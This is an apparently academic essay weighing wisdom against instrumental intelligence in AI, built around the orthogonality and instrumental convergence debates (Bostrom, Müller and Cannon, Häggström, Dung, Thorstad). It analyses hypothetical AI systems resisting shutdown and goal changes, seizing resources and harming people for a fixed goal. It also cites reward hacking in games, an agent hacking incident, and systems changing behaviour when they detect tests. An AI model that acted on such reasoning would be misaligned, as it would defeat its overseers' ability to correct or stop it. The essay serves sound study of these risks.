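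But someone who thinks that wisdom is a kind of intelligence can accept all this. Intelligence tests consist mostly of well-defined questions with one right answer, and handling a stubborn husband isn't that kind of problem. The relation may be weak only because the tests don't measure the kind of intelligence that messy problems require. Listing his offences was also a bad way to get him to stop, so a cleverer person wouldn't have done it.

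To separate wisdom from intelligence, we need a case in which ignoring other people never harms the agent. Suppose the hip patients are old and poor, don't complain, and will never interest a journalist. However far ahead the clever manager looks, she will find no reason to treat them unless she already cares about them or about doing her job properly. The wise manager treats them anyway. The objection is therefore right about foresight, a large part of what people call wisdom, but it doesn't account for concern for people who can't affect one's success. It could do so only if people also learned what to care about through intelligence, which is a much stronger claim.

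### Whether people invoke wisdom to keep a place for humans

We have some reason to be suspicious when people start to praise wisdom just as machines overtake them at other things. *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2023) quotes a 1988 address by Russell Ackoff, an American management theorist, who said that people would never be able to leave the generation of wisdom to machines, and that wisdom may well be what distinguishes us from them. He said this because he thought ethics depends on how people make a decision and not only on what they decide. That may be true, but machines also make decisions by some process, and Ackoff would need to show that no machine could use the right one.

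Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, by contrast, think artificial wisdom already exists to some degree. They define an agent as wise in a domain if it meets a specification of how to act in every situation so as to create practical and ethical value. This definition makes machine wisdom possible, but largely by moving the difficulty into the specification. Nobody knows how to write one for running a hospital, for example. They also call the wisdom of current language models "illusory", because it reaches the models indirectly, through language. This description fits the moral advice well, since some of what impressed the raters may have been the wisdom of thousands of people whose writing the model had learned from.

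The distinction between cleverness and wisdom is more than two thousand years older than computers, although Ackoff's remark does look like an attempt to reserve something for humans. Aristotle used the distinction to explain what is wrong with clever people who do evil. Grossmann and Brienza report that one person's wise reasoning varies from day to day at least as much as the average varies between people. So if machines lack wisdom, most people also lack it much of the time.

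People who say that machines can't be wise may be suspected of changing the standard to exclude them. They can answer that suspicion by naming a test in advance and applying it to people too. If an AI system passed the hospital test as often as experienced managers do, and a critic then said that real wisdom requires a childhood, it would be fair to conclude that the critic had changed the standard. Followers of Aristotle might sincerely say this, because they think wisdom depends on character and experience of life. But even they should admit that the system had judged well which goals to pursue, and a patient waiting for a hip replacement would probably care more about that judgment than about the system's character or experience.

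Johnson and colleagues ask how we would know if AI became wiser than people. A hospital board faces a smaller version of this problem when a manager says the board's target is a mistake. She may be right, or she may be making excuses for long waits, and the board members need some wisdom themselves to tell which.

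## Whether a superhuman goal-achiever could lack wisdom

Suppose the hospital board replaces its manager with an AI system that can run a hospital far better than any person, and gives it the same target of a lower average wait. The system would surely lower the average. It is less clear whether the system would also recognize that the target doesn't account for the woman with the ruined hip, and treat her because she is in pain.

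Many people expect a superhuman goal-achiever to be wise, because they think greater intelligence brings better morals. Dung rejects this view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), but his summary of the article explains the view's appeal. A smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. The forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes Aaronson's related argument that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in practice can't regard education as a way of making people morally better.

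But education can improve how people behave without changing what they ultimately want. A mother who learns that honey can give a baby botulism stops feeding it to her son, because she already wanted him to be well. The same fact would help someone who wanted to harm him. Aaronson's examples may therefore show only what knowledge does for people who already have ordinary human sympathies, which a machine might lack.

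### Bostrom's two theses

Aaronson rejects the *orthogonality thesis*. As Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on it would represent a possible agent. For example, an extremely intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or only to maximise the number of paperclips.

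The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't predict that a superintelligence would want to count sand, although Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like that than one with human values.

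Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence. He shows how much this leaves out with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone would, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

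Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A system that wants to count sand can't do it after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because if it stops wanting to count the sand, the sand will probably go uncounted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also lists acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. Bostrom compares such goals to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people do it because getting into trouble for not filing would interfere with many of their other goals.

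Together, the two theses explain how a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. A paperclip maximiser might harm people to get the land and energy they use, or to prevent them from switching it off.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for this danger contains a logical mistake. They set it out like this:

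1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

They believe both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Similarly, light suitcases are easy to carry, and Anna's pale yellow suitcase is light, but it doesn't follow that hers is easy to carry, because "light" refers to weight in the first statement and color in the second.

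According to Müller and Cannon, people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control are imagining something like a human mind, only more capable. This is *general intelligence*, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis, on the other hand, is about instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal it is given. If we use either meaning throughout, they argue, one premise stops being believable:

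| Premise | With instrumental intelligence | With general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would be out of human control | Doubtful | True |
| Any level of intelligence can go with any goals | True | Doubtful |

General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a generally superintelligent machine would have both. This doesn't rescue the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. A machine's skill at finding means might place no limit on its goals, but its ability to reflect on those goals might still limit them. Similarly, a woman's eye colour may be unrelated to her height but still be related to her parents' eye colours.

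Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. According to Müller and Cannon, people who worry about superintelligence suppose that the machine could have the first four thoughts but not the other ten. The first four include "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and the thought that killing all humans would improve its chances. The other ten include the thoughts that keeping a promise is better than breaking it and that some things matter more than winning at Go.

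This line looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. An ordinary Go program knows nothing except the game, so it can't worry about its power supply. But if a machine can step back far enough to realise that someone might turn it off, they ask, why would it stop before wondering whether winning was worth it? People often step back in this way. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose so that they both enjoy the game.

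But there is some reason to draw the line there. The first four thoughts all help the machine work out how to win. The thought that some things matter more than winning concerns whether to put winning first, and facts about power supplies and opponents can't settle that unless the machine has some other standard to compare winning with. The adult at the chessboard has such a standard because he cares about the child.

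They also illustrate the same difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders, while the general watches the whole battlefield and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view, but she is still trying to win the war. She would be questioning her final goal only if she asked whether the war was worth fighting.

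### Häggström's reply

Within months, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips and people are preventing it, escaping their control is a means to that goal, and instrumental intelligence is good at finding means. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

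Ethical reasoning is the obvious candidate for the wisdom that a superhuman goal-achiever could lack. Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a superintelligence to far exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. Häggström accepts that ethics is one of them, so he agrees that the Go machine could think about promises and about killing. But he points out that a thought can be "accessible" in two senses. The machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, but it wouldn't believe all of it. For example, greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false.

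According to Häggström, whether the machine would conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means winning fewer games of Go, the statement is false, because "everything else being equal" means the number of games won stays the same. The machine's intelligence would then lead it to reject the statement.

He treats changes of goal in a similar way. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, though he isn't sure how often. But to judge whether another goal is better, it needs a standard, and until it has changed its goal, the standard it uses is the goal it already has. In his example, a system that wants paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. With invented numbers, its choice might look like this:

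| Choice | Paperclips made | Forest preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old goal | 1 billion | None |
| Adopt the new goal | 10,000 | 5 million hectares |

Anyone who cares about forests would want the system to switch goals. But the system still cares only about paperclips while it is deciding, so it compares a billion paperclips with 10,000 and keeps its current goal.

An AI whose goal is to maximize paperclips would switch to another goal if that led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the more powerful AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The paperclip maximizer therefore rewrites its goal at once.

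Häggström, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy had already discussed such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The cases are counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any intelligence and any goal can be combined in any given environment. But they don't refute a weaker version, on which nearly every such pair can exist in some environment. They also give little reason to expect wisdom, since the prisoner never discovers that its old goal was foolish.

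The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had all along been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier.

This reply is consistent, but it comes close to making final goals permanent by definition. If a banker gives up his career to become a nurse, we could say that his real final goal was to do whatever seemed most worthwhile, but that wouldn't help his employer predict whether he would stay. The useful question is whether advanced AI systems will be more like the banker or the paperclip maximiser. Häggström later concedes that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals like the maximiser's are possible.

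Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent than such a machine. His human example of the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts also want to stop, and they judge their craving by other things they care about, such as their mothers. People can therefore revise a goal by weighing it against their other goals, without any outside standard. A machine with several goals could do this too, so Häggström's argument is strongest for a machine that has only one.

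### If there are moral truths

In the Go example, Häggström measures "better" by what the agent wants. *Moral realism* is the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If this view is true, the machine could make a mistake by denying that killing everyone is wrong.

Müller and Cannon think that without something like this, people who warn about AI could call human extinction a "risk" in their own ethics, but couldn't even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He seems to be right, because two people who both care about suffering can argue fruitfully about how to treat refugees, whether or not there are moral facts.

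But he admits that moral realism could defeat his argument. This would require that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The last condition is needed because a machine might learn that killing people violates the Ten Commandments, agree that it does, and keep killing because it cares only about Go. If all three conditions hold, he concedes, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably give up paperclips and do what morality requires.

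This might not save us, because morality might not require our survival. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if only pleasure had value. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to rearrange as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that we keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the rest of the accessible universe be used to maximize pleasure.

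Other possibilities lie between total freedom of goals and a single moral truth. A superintelligence that kept revising its goals might end up with one of several stable sets of goals, depending on the goals it started with. Häggström, who credits this idea to Stuart Armstrong, says designers would then need to work out which of these sets are good for us and start the system near one of them.

Häggström gives the Tall Order a probability above zero and concludes that this lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If the Tall Order has a 20% chance of being true, the overall risk is 8%. Someone who relied on moral truth for safety would need to be almost certain of it.

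Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, the view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them, while 45% leaned the other way. If these opinions were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

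### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung argues that even a strong form of moral internalism wouldn't guarantee that a superintelligence was moral. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers about honesty, give his students good advice, and cheat his tenants without any reluctance. Philosophers call such a person an *amoralist*. Strong internalists usually accept that he could exist, but they deny that he sincerely judges cheating to be wrong, because they think a sincere judgement would give him some motive not to cheat.

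A superintelligence could likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist could say only that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, and Dung remarks that this is not comforting. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

Häggström's Tall Order is harder to dismiss because it says that any sufficiently intelligent agent would know the moral truth. If knowing it requires genuine moral judgement, and genuine judgement brings sufficient motivation, the superintelligence would have to act well. The weak point is then the Tall Order's assumption that intelligence alone is enough for moral knowledge. Bostrom had already allowed that an agent could be superb at planning while lacking some other faculty needed to understand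 moral facts fully, and the professor could lack that faculty despite knowing every argument in the library.

Müller and Cannon considered a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation. They thought this idea would replace the orthogonality thesis, since anyone who assumes that the machine isn't motivated by morality no longer needs the thesis. Dung thinks the thesis meant this all along, because it is about final goals, not skill at moral reasoning. His seems to be the better reading of Bostrom, since a machine could answer every ethical question perfectly and still be the kind of machine Bostrom described.

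Dung also discusses a more practical objection from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. If so, developers might not be able to remove a system's sensitivity to moral matters without seriously damaging its general intelligence. An immoral superintelligence would then be possible but unlikely. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. Dung again replies that recognising what matters morally isn't the same as caring about it, since a torturer, for example, also has to be good at noticing pain.

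Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, because developers can use it to train a system towards almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. They do this very competently, but their skill did not give them a better grasp of what was worth doing.

But a program that goes round in circles can't do complex real-world work such as running a hospital, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle many such tasks with just any reward. Some goals may make such abilities much harder to learn. A system's final goal is also harder to identify if its developers trained it in some other way. Language models first learn to predict text and then usually go through reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how far the evidence from games applies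 to them.

### Whether a machine would do what serves its goals

Instrumental convergence has its own critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, breaks the fear of power-hungry machines into separate claims:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

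Thorstad thinks people often argue for the first claim and then take the others for granted. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, he argues that a system that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly enough to make it overthrow humanity.

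The size of the benefit matters too. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Suppose a robot has to water a garden once, and a spare watering can would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.1%. Having the spare would promote the robot's goal in a sense, but if the robot also cares about the neighbours, such a small gain gives it very little reason to steal their watering can.

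These are good reasons to doubt that every capable system would seek power, but they are weaker for a system with only one goal. A robot whose only goal was the watering would steal the can if doing so had no downside. Whether Thorstad is right about real systems therefore depends partly on how many other goals they have and how strong those goals are.

To show that they might, Thorstad uses an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can try out treatments. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this in the machine's place. Its answer was no, and the reason it gave was that it would want to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is real evidence against the old worry that a machine would misunderstand what people mean. But it is much weaker evidence about what a model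 would do, because the amoral professor would also have given the right answer.

Critics have also attacked the claim that an agent has reason to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once it has abandoned a goal, the requirement no longer applies to that goal. If a woman stops wanting to be a concert pianist, she isn't irrational to give up her daily practice.

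This seems right for goals that fade, but it is less convincing when an agent deliberately changes its goals. Suppose someone offers a father a pill that will make him stop caring about his children. He still cares about them while deciding whether to take it, so taking it would be a terrible way to get what he wants. Häggström's paperclip maximiser is in the same position when it considers rewriting its goal.

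Perhaps the father refuses because he believes it is wrong to neglect one's children. In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of its authors accepts that moral beliefs might give an agent a reason to keep its goals, but says that defenders of the convergence thesis can't rely on them, because the thesis doesn't assume moral realism. That is fair, but the father doesn't need a moral belief to refuse, because wanting his children to be well is enough. So a machine would probably resist deliberately changing its goals, though they might still drift without any failure of rationality. Such drift could make it wiser, but the argument gives no reason to expect that.

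### What follows for wisdom

Accounts of wisdom disagree about whether it requires good ends. If it does, a wise superintelligence is benevolent by definition, but this doesn't make developers more likely to build one. An honest accountant, by definition, doesn't steal from her clients, but a client can't infer from this that his own accountant is honest. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could be far better than people at achieving goals and have no wisdom of this kind. Dung points out that his argument doesn't settle how hard it would be to give an advanced AI system good goals, so it remains open whether developers would manage to build a wise one.

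If wisdom is only skilled metacognition, a superhuman goal-achiever would probably need a lot of it, and could use it for bad ends, as a con man does. A paperclip maximiser with this skill would make fewer mistakes and so be more dangerous.

The same skill would prevent some accidents if the system's goal were to do what the hospital board meant, because the system would ask when it was unsure. If its goal were only to lower the average, it would have no reason to ask unless the answer could help it do so.

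Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Even if the agents did so knowingly, the incident doesn't show that they had a fixed final goal or were unable to question their task. A salesman who forges signatures to meet his quota usually knows this is wrong, and might be ashamed if someone made him think about it. The incident also doesn't show how a far more intelligent system would behave.

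It also doesn't settle the dispute between Häggström and his opponents. Müller and Cannon concluded that the main danger is highly capable instrumental AI that people design or use badly, and they thought such AI could do very serious damage without being superintelligent.

A board that tested a system in a simulated hospital could still be wrong about the system's goals. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.
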